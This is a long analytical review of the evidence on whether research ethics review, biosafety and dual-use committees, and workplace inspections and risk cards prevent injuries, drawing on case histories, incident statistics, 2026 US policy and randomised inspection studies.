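Lynch helped found the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) to work on these problems. In *The Problem*, AEREO observes that researchers have studied the burdens of review well but its benefits very little, partly because a harm that occurred is easier to document than one a committee prevented.

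### Disagreement, cost and delay

The burdens of ethics review are well documented. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sent one low-risk study to 43 sites of the US veterans' health system for review and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. One site exempted the study, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Most of the resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent form, and only 12% of sites required any change to procedures or substance. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

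The sites can't all have judged the risk correctly. The sociologist Laura Stark, who has observed IRBs at work, partly defended them at the 2024 meeting. She said that each committee tends to follow its own precedents, so two committees can disagree while each treats its own researchers consistently. That is fair to the researchers, but a participant's protection still depends on which hospital she attends. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, treats consistency as a minimum measure of quality, whereas Holly Taylor, who moderated the meeting, thought it the wrong measure of effectiveness. Both views have merit, because wide disagreement about the same study means that some committees are wrong, but committees that agree may all be making the same mistake.

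Repeated local review is the clearest case of waste. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2012) found that it was likely to be burdensome in studies with several sites. Since 2020, federal rules have generally required federally funded studies of this kind to use one IRB for all their American sites. This should save time, but it removes the second committee that might have caught what the first one missed. That loss is probably small, since most sites in the veterans' study changed nothing of substance.

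When a single committee reviews a study, more depends on that committee. Independent IRBs, which belong to no research institution and charge for their work, reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that these companies have a reason to approve studies too readily. In 2009 GAO reported an undercover test: it had invented a medical device and sent the protocol to three independent IRBs, one of which approved it. The failure was alarming, but three IRBs are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and the test included no university committees for comparison.

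Delays caused by review can also do harm. If a trial is testing a treatment that turns out to save lives, delaying the trial means that some patients die before they can receive it. *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research* (Whitney and Schneider, 2011) presents a way to count those deaths. They are not research incidents and nobody reports them to an IRB, but a fair account of whether review protects people should include them.

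### Two approved studies that went wrong

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study of how healthy airways protect themselves against asthma. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug that blocks certain nerve signals. Her lungs failed, and she died about a month later.

The application to the IRB had cited reports of about 20 people who had previously inhaled hexamethonium. Even if none of them was harmed, a sample of 20 can only rule out a risk of harm above about 14%. The FDA had never approved the drug for inhalation. The investigator had searched a medical database that then went back only to 1966, and he missed papers from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. The IRB did not ask for better evidence. OHRP concluded that a routine search would have found the link. It also found that the IRB did not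 individually discuss most new protocols at its full meetings, and that the consent form called the drug a "medication" without saying that it lacked approval for this use.

There was a later chance to prevent the death. The first volunteer in the study developed a cough and shortness of breath that lasted about a week. The researchers did not report this to the IRB and continued the study, in which Roche was the third volunteer.

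OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins that July and lifted the suspension within days, with conditions. According to *Protecting Research Subjects* (Steinbrook, 2002), the university then added review committees and tightened its requirements for literature searches. Savulescu, Chalmers and Blunt had made a similar proposal in *Are Research Ethics Committees Behaving Unethically?* (1996), urging committees to demand a systematic review of earlier research before approving a new study.

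The second case involved a drug that no human had ever taken. In March 2006, at a private research unit in a London hospital, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells, and two others received a placebo. Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006), who treated the men, reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Their organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

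Both the British medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The safety case relied heavily on tests in monkeys, which had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. The Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), a government inquiry led by Gordon Duff, concluded that the animal studies had met regulatory requirements but failed to predict a safe dose for humans. The inquiry calculated that the first dose would have occupied about 90% of the drug's target receptors. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) later traced the difference between the species to a type of immune cell that carries the drug's target in humans but not in those monkeys.

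An ethics committee could hardly have known about the monkey cells, but a reviewer could have suggested a longer gap between infusions without being an immunologist. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they had dosed most or all of the men before the first became seriously ill. A gap of several hours would probably have limited the harm to one man.

The inquiry recommended setting the first dose more cautiously, based on the smallest amount likely to have any biological effect, and leaving time between dosing the first participants. It also recommended that independent experts advise on the riskiest new drugs before approval. European guidance adopted much of this in 2007. These changes were sensible but did not prevent the next disaster. In January 2016, a volunteer in an approved drug trial in Rennes, France, went to hospital after several days of doses. Staff gave the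 other five men in his group another dose the next morning. The hospitalised volunteer died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. European regulators revised their guidance again in 2017.

The Johns Hopkins committee clearly failed Gelinas's test, because the warning was in print and nobody on the committee asked for a thorough search. The British committee is harder to judge. It had reasonable grounds to accept the dose, which the regulator had also accepted, but weaker grounds to accept the timetable. In Baltimore and Rennes, researchers also continued dosing after the first person fell ill. An automatic pause at that point, lasting until someone independent had reviewed the case, might therefore prevent more injuries than a longer application form. Three disasters are too few to estimate how often such a rule would help.

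### What happened before committees existed

Defenders of review can answer that its main benefit is discouraging researchers from proposing harmful studies in the first place. Before the law required IRBs, Beecher's *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966) described 22 studies in which researchers had endangered patients, often without the patients' knowledge. Few researchers would now propose a study like the Tuskegee syphilis study, and it is hard to imagine a committee approving one.

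This argument is plausible, but the dates don't fit it neatly. The Tuskegee study, the best-known abuse in American research, ended after an Associated Press article exposed it in 1972, two years before the National Research Act. Some review existed by then. The National Institutes of Health had guidelines for research at its own hospital in 1953 and extended its policy to the institutions it funded in 1966, as SACHRP recounts. Expert review also failed to stop the study. In 1969 a panel of experts convened by the government's Communicable Disease Center considered it and recommended that it continue. That panel was not an IRB, which must now include a non-scientist and make sure that participants give informed consent.

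Other changes in the same years could have made abuse rarer without committees. Courts strengthened patients' right to informed consent, journalists took more interest in medical scandals, and doctors lost some of their freedom to decide what was good for people. APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* proposes comparing the rate of incidents across decades, but that would not separate the effect of review from the effects of other changes. Review started at one hospital, then spread to funded institutions and later more widely. This staggered start could have provided a natural experiment if anyone had counted injuries in the same way throughout.

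Judging by this history, review, together with consent rules and the threat of losing federal money, has probably made it much harder to run a study whose abuse is obvious from the written plan. The history provides much less evidence about accidents in studies whose researchers mean well, as they did in Baltimore and London. Those accidents are now rare in at least some settings. *Quantifying the Risks of Non-oncology Phase I Research in Healthy Volunteers* (Emanuel and colleagues, 2015) reports no deaths among 27,185 participants in 475 early drug trials run by Pfizer, which puts the upper limit on the risk of death at about 1 in 9,000. But such trials need ethics approval before they begin, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison, and we can't tell how much of that safety the committees provided.

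## Biosafety and dual-use review of laboratory research

Laboratories in the United States and Canada that handle dangerous pathogens must report many of their accidents to the government, so biosafety has national incident counts that research on human participants lacks. These counts help explain how laboratory accidents happen, but they are much less useful for judging review committees, because nobody publishes them alongside the committees' requirements for the projects involved.

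### What a biosafety committee checks

A biosafety committee mainly decides on containment, meaning the rooms, equipment and practices that keep an organism away from people. Laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is close to an ordinary teaching laboratory, while level 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, requires either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. Biologists also sort organisms into four risk groups by how dangerous they are to people and whether a treatment exists.

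The University at Albany, a public university in New York State, requires approval before anyone starts work with agents in Risk Group 2 or above, human blood, toxins or transgenic animals. The researcher submits a risk assessment, a management plan and, for each agent, a short reference document covering its hazards, required protective equipment and spill response. A committee may demand changes before it approves the work. After approval, the researcher confirms every year that the project is still as described and submits a new application for any new procedure. University officials can also inspect the project.

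A biosafety committee looks for ways an organism might escape. It could prevent an infection by moving a procedure to a higher biosafety level, replacing a needle with a blunt tool, or keeping an untrained student away from the freezer where the organism is stored. Dual-use reviewers also consider how someone could misuse the results, even if the organism never escapes.

The difference between biosafety and dual-use review became obvious in 2011, when research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both groups had worked in high containment. The US government's biosecurity advisers became involved when the papers were already headed for publication and they could do little more than recommend withholding methods. They asked the journals to leave out details, then changed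 their minds a few months later. The government adopted a dual-use policy in March 2012 so that funders would look for such work earlier, and a second policy, published in the Federal Register (2014), extended the duty to the institutions that receive the money.

The same people often do both biosafety and dual-use review. At Albany, the biosafety committee helps researchers decide whether their work counts as dual-use and writes the plan for managing the risk. This saves time, but a microbiologist who knows how to contain a virus may have no particular insight into who would want to misuse it.

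### Separating review from containment, training and licensing

A laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen usually has a review committee, sealed rooms, trained staff and a government registration. Each could plausibly prevent accidents. A safety cabinet draws air away from the worker's face whether or not a committee reviewed the project, training affects what people do when unsupervised, and a regulator can inspect a laboratory and close it. The most dangerous laboratories have the most of all four safeguards, so comparing them with ordinary laboratories shows almost nothing about the effect of any one safeguard.

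No study seems to have isolated the committee's effect on incidents. The nearest substitute is to ask which causes of accidents a committee could have affected. *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, from Judicial Watch, a conservative group that sues for government records, reproduces one federal breakdown of the causes of 193 accidental releases. Of these, 138 happened when someone handled a pathogen or toxin outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Failures of protective clothing caused 22, needles and similar exposures 10, spills 9, and equipment faults 9. A committee can require the cabinet in the protocol, and probably already had in many of these cases, but whether workers use it depends on training and supervision. Some of the 138 probably happened when hospital laboratories opened a patient's sample without knowing what was in it, which no research committee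 would have reviewed.

Investigators also tend to look for causes close to the accident. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Reporting Summary October to December 2024* (2025) describes a worker who pricked a finger with a needle carrying bacteria. It lists human error as the root cause, and sharps training and less "extra hand movement" as the remedies. A review committee would want to know whether the experiment needed a needle, but the summary doesn't record whether anyone asked.

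### What the incident counts contain

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of these agents. A release means that a worker was exposed or that the agent got past the primary containment barrier. In 2024, the latest year covered by its annual reports, the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. No release led to illness, death or spread outside the laboratory. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the material in the other.

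Zero illnesses is good news, but by the rule of three it only rules out a chance of illness much above 1% per release. The result also partly reflects how staff are monitored and treated after an accident, not just luck or containment, because exposed workers often get preventive antibiotics.

The trend is harder to interpret. The programme received 199 reports of possible occupational exposure in 2015, when 291 organisations were registered, according to Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016). None of the 908 workers monitored by their employers fell ill. By 2024, only 230 organisations were registered. If the report counts for the two years are comparable, reports per organisation rose by about three-quarters. Laboratories may have become less careful, or more willing to report. The rate is also questionable because the reports can include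 releases at hospital laboratories that never registered and so are not counted among the organisations.

Canada covers a much wider range of pathogens and publishes a rate. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *2024 Annual Surveillance Report on Exposure Incidents* counts 71 confirmed exposure incidents involving 132 people, or 67.5 incidents per 1,000 active licences. With so few incidents, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from about 53 to 85, so the increase from 61.5 in 2023 is weak evidence of a real change. One person had a confirmed laboratory infection, and the agency suspected two more. Almost two-thirds of the incidents involved Risk Group 2 pathogens, the kind that ordinary university laboratories handle.

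| Count | Incidents | Infections | Denominator | What laboratories must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2015 | 199 | 0 | 291 registered organisations | Exposures to listed agents, and escapes past primary containment |
| US, 2024 | 273 | 0 | 230 registered organisations; 8,902 people with access | The same |
| Canada, 2024 | 71 | 1 confirmed, 2 suspected | About 1,050 licences | Exposures to any regulated human pathogen or toxin |

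Neither country publishes how many hours people spend handling pathogens, which a safety analyst would want as the denominator for an incident rate. A licence can cover one room or a whole campus.

Published reviews of laboratory-acquired infections go back further but have no denominator. *Laboratory-associated infections* (Pike, 1976) collected 3,921 cases from surveys and published reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes from laboratories. Laboratories are probably safer than in Pike's day, given better safety cabinets, vaccines and the end of pipetting by mouth, but comparing the two totals can't show by how much. Pike gathered cases over several decades, partly by writing to laboratories, whereas the newer review relied on published reports, and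 few journals publish routine cases such as food poisoning caught in the laboratory.

### How many incidents go unreported

Scientists admit in surveys that they don't report some accidents. *Safety survey reveals lab risks* (Van Noorden, 2013) described a survey of about 2,400 scientists in which more than a quarter of the junior researchers had had an injury they never told their supervisor about. *Needlestick Injuries among Surgeons in Training* (Makary et al., 2007) found worse reporting among surgeons in training. Of the respondents who had pricked themselves, 51% had not reported their most recent injury to the hospital's health service, although they worked around patients with HIV and hepatitis. Neither survey covered high-containment laboratories, where workers have more reason to want treatment and more colleagues watching.

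Even the regulator's own count of incidents has been badly incomplete. The Select Agent Program had identified 10 incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories sent out pathogens they wrongly believed they had killed. In 2016 GAO found 11 more from the same period.

Even a laboratory that honestly reported every accident it knew about could miss exposures that make people ill, because many workers never notice the accident. Pike could trace fewer than one infection in five to a known accident. In about another fifth, the only known link was that the person had worked with the agent. Most of the rest involved infected animals, patients' samples, droplets in the air or an unidentified source.

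How people who report incidents are treated also matters. The Canadian agency promises that reporting an incident will not trigger enforcement, whereas failing to report one may. *Mitigating risks from dual use research*, by the American think tank IFP, proposes anonymous, no-fault reporting to find out whether researchers follow the dual-use rules. Some universities publish their own lists of incidents, which differ in what they leave out. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, which runs two level 4 laboratories, has disclosed 69 potential exposures since 2002, according to Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases*. The university's list omits events in which officials decided that nobody could have been exposed, so it contains few of the near misses that a committee could learn from.

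It seems safest to treat the national counts as minimums that could be too low by half or more. The illness figures are more trustworthy than the exposure figures, because a laboratory would struggle to hide a case of a rare disease that its staff were working with. Small changes from year to year deserve hardly any trust.

### The federal laboratory incidents of 2014

Three incidents at US government laboratories came to light within weeks of each other in 2014. All happened at well-funded institutions with biosafety staff, written rules and regular inspections.

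In June, a high-containment laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared samples of anthrax bacteria for a new identification technique. Staff treated the bacteria with acid, checked a sample for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent the material to colleagues in lower-containment laboratories who wore no breathing protection. A week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had happened to stay in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but none fell ill.

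CDC's own *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) found that the overriding factor in the incident was that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the study. Such a review could easily have prevented the incident. A reviewer who knew anthrax would have known that its spores survive treatments that kill most bacteria, and might have asked why the team was using a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done. The Select Agent Program had registered and inspected the laboratory, but registration covered the facility and its staff, and nobody outside the team had reviewed this procedure. NIH rules would not have required a biosafety committee to review it either, since they cover recombinant DNA and the bacteria were presumably unmodified.

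This is among the best evidence that reviewing a specific plan can prevent an accident, though investigators always find it easier to name a missing safeguard than to prove it would have worked. The same laboratory had also sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006, so the hazard was already known there. In 2004, researchers in Beijing apparently caught SARS from virus that colleagues believed they had inactivated. The outbreak infected nine people, one of whom died.

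The second incident was a failure to follow procedure. Earlier in 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild poultry virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to an agriculture department laboratory, where chickens infected with it died. CDC's investigation found that the scientist had probably handled both viruses in the same session and finished in 51 minutes, when the proper procedure would have taken at least 90. A committee's review of the proper procedure would therefore not have covered what he did. Laboratory staff knew about the contamination in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it until July.

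Project review could not have caught the third incident, because nobody had proposed an experiment to review. On July 1, staff clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus near Washington found old vials of smallpox virus, some of it still viable after about sixty years. An inventory search would have found the vials, and the government later ordered such searches.

CDC stopped shipments from its high-containment laboratories until each had passed a safety check, and put a senior official in charge of laboratory safety. In 2015 the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah turned out to have been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for about a decade, in the same mistaken belief that it was dead. In 2017 the Select Agent rules began to require laboratories to test their methods for killing pathogens and to keep records of each use. Nobody has measured whether the 2017 rule reduced such errors,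 but it is more likely to have worked than most reforms, because it requires laboratories to test the step that failed at both CDC and Dugway.

### What enhanced-pathogen review has decided

In October 2014 the US government also paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel in the health department to review proposals to create or use "enhanced" pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By early 2023 the panel had examined three projects. Two influenza projects went ahead. For the third, NIH funded alternative experiments that avoided the enhanced pathogen.

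Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, says the panel reviewed a handful of projects and allowed almost all of them. It complains that the panel never vetted coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that NIH had helped fund. NIH maintained that those experiments did not meet the policy's definition of research that required review. Whichever side is right, the dispute illustrates the panel's main weakness: it saw only what the funding agency sent it, and the policy exempted work to develop vaccines or track natural outbreaks.

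Three decisions are too few to estimate how well the panel judged risk. A high approval rate might also mean that scientists had already dropped or softened their worst ideas. The number of projects affected also depends on how dangerous work is defined. A narrow definition sent only three projects to review in five years. A broader one, used in a 2025 search for dangerous work, led to the suspension of 40 projects that remained paused in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American debate. About half of those 40 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so many of them could hardly start a pandemic.

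### US policy in December 2026

The May 2024 policy divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research in general, and Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which also needed review by a federal department. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than a year.

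The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, drops the old lists of named agents. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include making an agent spread more easily, helping it to evade immunity or drugs, widening the range of species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Work that only might produce such a result can go ahead after the following steps:

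1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal qualifies and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, she and a new committee at her institution, with at least five scientifically qualified members, weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency wants to fund the work, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays clear of the ban.
4. A single national review body, independent of the researcher, makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days.
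5. The institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists both preventing biosafety incidents and improving accountability among the policy's aims. A researcher who finds that her project may meet the policy's definition of high-risk research must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

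The policy sets out accountability in much more detail than prevention. Several people must certify each application, a false certification can support a fraud claim, and the penalty is severe. Prevention depends on researchers predicting what an experiment will do and being willing to report surprises that could halt their own projects. They face a penalty for staying silent, but the policy does not promise, as Canada does, to protect those who report honestly.

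The policy lets the national body audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers in self-assessments each year. If the body published how many were wrong, funders would know for the first time how much dangerous work the screening misses. The policy requires an annual public report on the body's recommendations, but doesn't explicitly require the report to include audit results.

Scientists disagree about the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion. In an article translated by Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious-disease research generally.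 Both concerns are reasonable because the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" is open to wide interpretation.

The national review body was due by October 18, 2026, and the agencies' detailed guidance by November 17. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist, even if the deadlines pass. The policy mostly does not cover privately funded laboratories unless their institution also takes federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

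Ordinary biosafety review is changing separately. The existing NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA still apply, but NIH took comments until October 19 on a draft replacement. It would take effect six months after the final text is published, so June 2027 at the earliest. The draft would extend committee review to unmodified human pathogens, a gap that left the CDC anthrax work without such review. It would also let a single committee member approve some lower-risk experiments, much as ethics committees do with expedited review.

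### Published minutes and a possible test

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains that institutions must post online the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting since June 1, 2025. Previously, anyone who wanted an institution's minutes had to ask for them. NIH provides a template but for now lets committees choose their own format. Albany, for instance, posts one document a month.

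The rule making committee minutes public clearly improves accountability, because a neighbour or journalist can now look up what a committee approved and who attended. It might also make members more careful in their reviews, or only in what they write down. The minutes can't show whether an approved project later had an accident, and an institution may have recorded a vigorous argument only as "discussion followed".

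They may be more useful to researchers, who could read thousands of decisions and count how often committees change a plan in a way that removes a hazard. The draft policy, which NIH (2026) compares with the current rules, would also require institutions to use standard forms for minutes and incidents and to post every incident report, including minor ones that no longer go to NIH. Researchers could then match a project's approval with what happened in the laboratory, which current data don't allow.

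The change could also serve as a natural experiment. Some universities, including Albany, already require committee approval for unmodified pathogens, while others will start only when the new rule requires it. If incidents fell more at the universities that had just started, review probably contributed, provided that other safety measures had not changed at the same time. At Canada's incident rate, detecting a halving would take roughly 660 licence-years in each group, which is possible nationally but not for one campus. Because public posting would begin at the same time as the expanded review, establishing a baseline would require institutions to start counting incidents in the same way during the six months before the rule takes effect, and ideally well before that.

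### Biology done with AI

Biologists now use AI models to predict protein shapes and to design new proteins and whole genomes. Work done only on a computer involves no biological material to contain, so a biosafety committee ordinarily has no reason to review it. The committee's authority begins when someone makes the DNA or puts it into a cell.

The July 2026 policy draws nearly the same line. It covers proposals to build or modify dangerous agents designed on a computer, but it does not ban purely computational work, even the design of new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous projects. This line is sensible for preventing accidents, since a computer file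 can't infect anyone. It is weaker against misuse, because a published design or model may help someone whose laboratory no committee oversees. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop where participants discussed research that raised concern but might fall outside the dual-use definitions then in force.

Companies that make DNA to order provide another check if they screen orders for dangerous sequences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has designed a workable system for federally funded science and that Congress should extend it to everyone else. AI can weaken this check. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known harmful proteins,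 without making any, and ran the sequences through several companies' screening software. Some programs missed many of them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Biosafety committees almost never face planted-fault tests like this one, which led to a measured improvement in detection.

A few developers of biological models have assessed misuse before release. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts before its 2024 launch of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how molecules fit together. The team behind Evo 2, an openly available model of DNA (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025), left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, then confirmed that the model performed poorly on them. This safeguard may not last, because anyone can train an open model further. Black and colleagues (2025) recovered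 some of the missing ability through further training in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*.

Such assessments are rare. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the others are probably too limited to need them, so the figure overstates the gap. Still, it means most developers have no safeguard whose results anyone could study.

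No outcome data seem to exist for the review of AI-designed organisms and proteins. Nobody publishes how many of them laboratories build each year, how many of those projects a committee reviewed, or how many went wrong. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports building about 300 AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria, 16 of which worked. Biosafety forms could include a checkbox for such designs, which would at least provide the denominator for an incident rate.

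The National Academies have recommended waiting for evidence before restricting AI-enabled biology. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the government would decide in advance which new abilities call for action and avoid blanket limits based on hypothetical risks. This suits a field in which most work is harmless, but it depends on someone testing the models often enough to notice when one of those abilities appears, and on the response being ready before a laboratory builds a model's design.

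## Risk forms and safety inspections in other workplaces

Ethics and biosafety committees have almost no data on whether they prevent injuries. Factories, building sites and hospitals have much more, because thousands of them do similar work, and insurers and regulators count their injuries. They use many of the same tools as research institutions, including inspections, risk forms and checklists. Some of these tools seem to work much better than others, which gives a rough idea of which parts of a research review are worth doing.

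### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from about 8% to 40% for costs. Inspections probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

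The researchers did not have the regulator's list of candidates, so they built the comparison group themselves. They matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. If several firms qualified, they took the one closest in size. They then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that grades studies, rates the causal evidence as only moderate because the comparison group was built this way. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited, so a few firms they skipped may be among the controls. But the two groups had similar injury numbers and trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference unlikely.

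The choice of injury data mattered just as much. Most earlier studies relied on the injury logs that employers must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, which raises the reporting rate. In the late 1980s, very large manufacturing plants more than doubled their reported injury rates after the regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the team used workers' compensation claims instead because an inspection doesn't change anyone's incentives to record those. Few research institutions have a similarly independent count of injuries.

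The benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. Inspections did not seem to reduce jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls. However, the study covered only single-site firms in hazardous industries under one regulator, and it couldn't measure how the fear of an inspection changes what firms do.

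### Later tests of federal inspections

The federal regulator, OSHA, randomised inspections on a larger scale. Under a programme called Site-Specific Targeting, it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office had too few inspectors for its whole list, software chose at random which workplaces to visit. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

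*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a smaller effect from the same lottery, using the analysis that the team had registered in advance. Over four years, serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection and by an estimated 4% at those that inspectors actually visited, or 0.8 injuries per inspection (p = 0.07). The 4% is probably lower than the 9% partly because it doesn't adjust for inspections in the control group, where inspectors visited about a quarter of workplaces within three years. The 9% may be closer to the effect of inspecting a workplace that nobody would otherwise visit, but the registered analysis gave the researchers less freedom to choose a method that produced a favorable result.

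Inspections look like good value even on the smaller estimate. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, and the researchers estimated that a serious injury costs workers, employers and everyone else about $54,000 combined. Preventing 0.8 injuries would save about $43,000, before subtracting what employers spent fixing hazards.

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on the inspection list with workplaces just below it. In the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, inspections reduced injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a job transfer by about 20%. It found no effect in later years. An evaluation for the labour department, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), made the same kind of comparison using 7,045 worksites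 in a single round of the programme. Li and Singleton report that the evaluation found only a small effect that could have been due to chance, and that they found much the same when they limited their own data to that year.

The estimates differ on how large the benefit is and how long it lasts, but they all show a benefit. An inspector's visit therefore seems to prevent a modest share of ordinary injuries.

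The threat of a visit may prevent fewer injuries than an actual visit. A workplace just above the cutoff was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces on either side of the cutoff that OSHA had not picked for a visit, and found no difference in later injuries. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because managers could hardly have known which side they were on. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector turned up, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year. By contrast, a researcher who must submit every hazardous project to a committee knows that each one will be reviewed.

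### Take 5 cards

Safety inspectors see the work and can order changes, but workers can fill in a risk form without anyone doing either. "Take 5" cards are short written risk assessments that workers complete just before a task, ticking boxes about their training and equipment and listing hazards and controls. Companies in construction, mining and other industries use them under more than thirty names. Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested them on an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers.

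The researchers first watched ordinary use of the cards for three months. Site managers then pressed every worker to complete three cards a day for two weeks, made the cards optional, banned them, and finally made them optional again. Workers handed in about 101 cards a day in the intensive phase, roughly 9 to 11 in the optional phases and, officially, none during the ban. Throughout, a researcher talked to crews and recorded signs of "heedfulness", such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague.

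The team tested four ways a card might make work safer. It also asked whether cards served as proof of *due diligence*, meaning reasonable care to meet safety duties.

| Possible function | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Planning: the worker notices a hazard and changes the plan | Many workers filled in cards before reaching the site. Nobody changed a plan during or just after completing a card, though workers did change plans for other reasons. |
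| Heedfulness: the worker stays more alert afterwards | Observed behaviour did not differ between the phases. |
| Education: workers gradually learn about hazards | The study was too short to test this properly. The cards gave little information, and experienced workers said they had learned from mentors. |
| Hazard reporting: managers find patterns across many cards | Managers did not read the cards systematically. Workers often listed hazards that were absent and controls that they never used. |
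| Due diligence: the card shows that someone took care | Workers and supervisors did use cards this way, mainly to protect themselves from blame inside the company. |

The planning result is the most convincing. One worker had a booklet of completed cards, and another joked, "Do you want to see me do one blind?" A card written before the worker sees the site can't improve the plan for work there. Sometimes one person filled in cards for the whole crew while the others started work.

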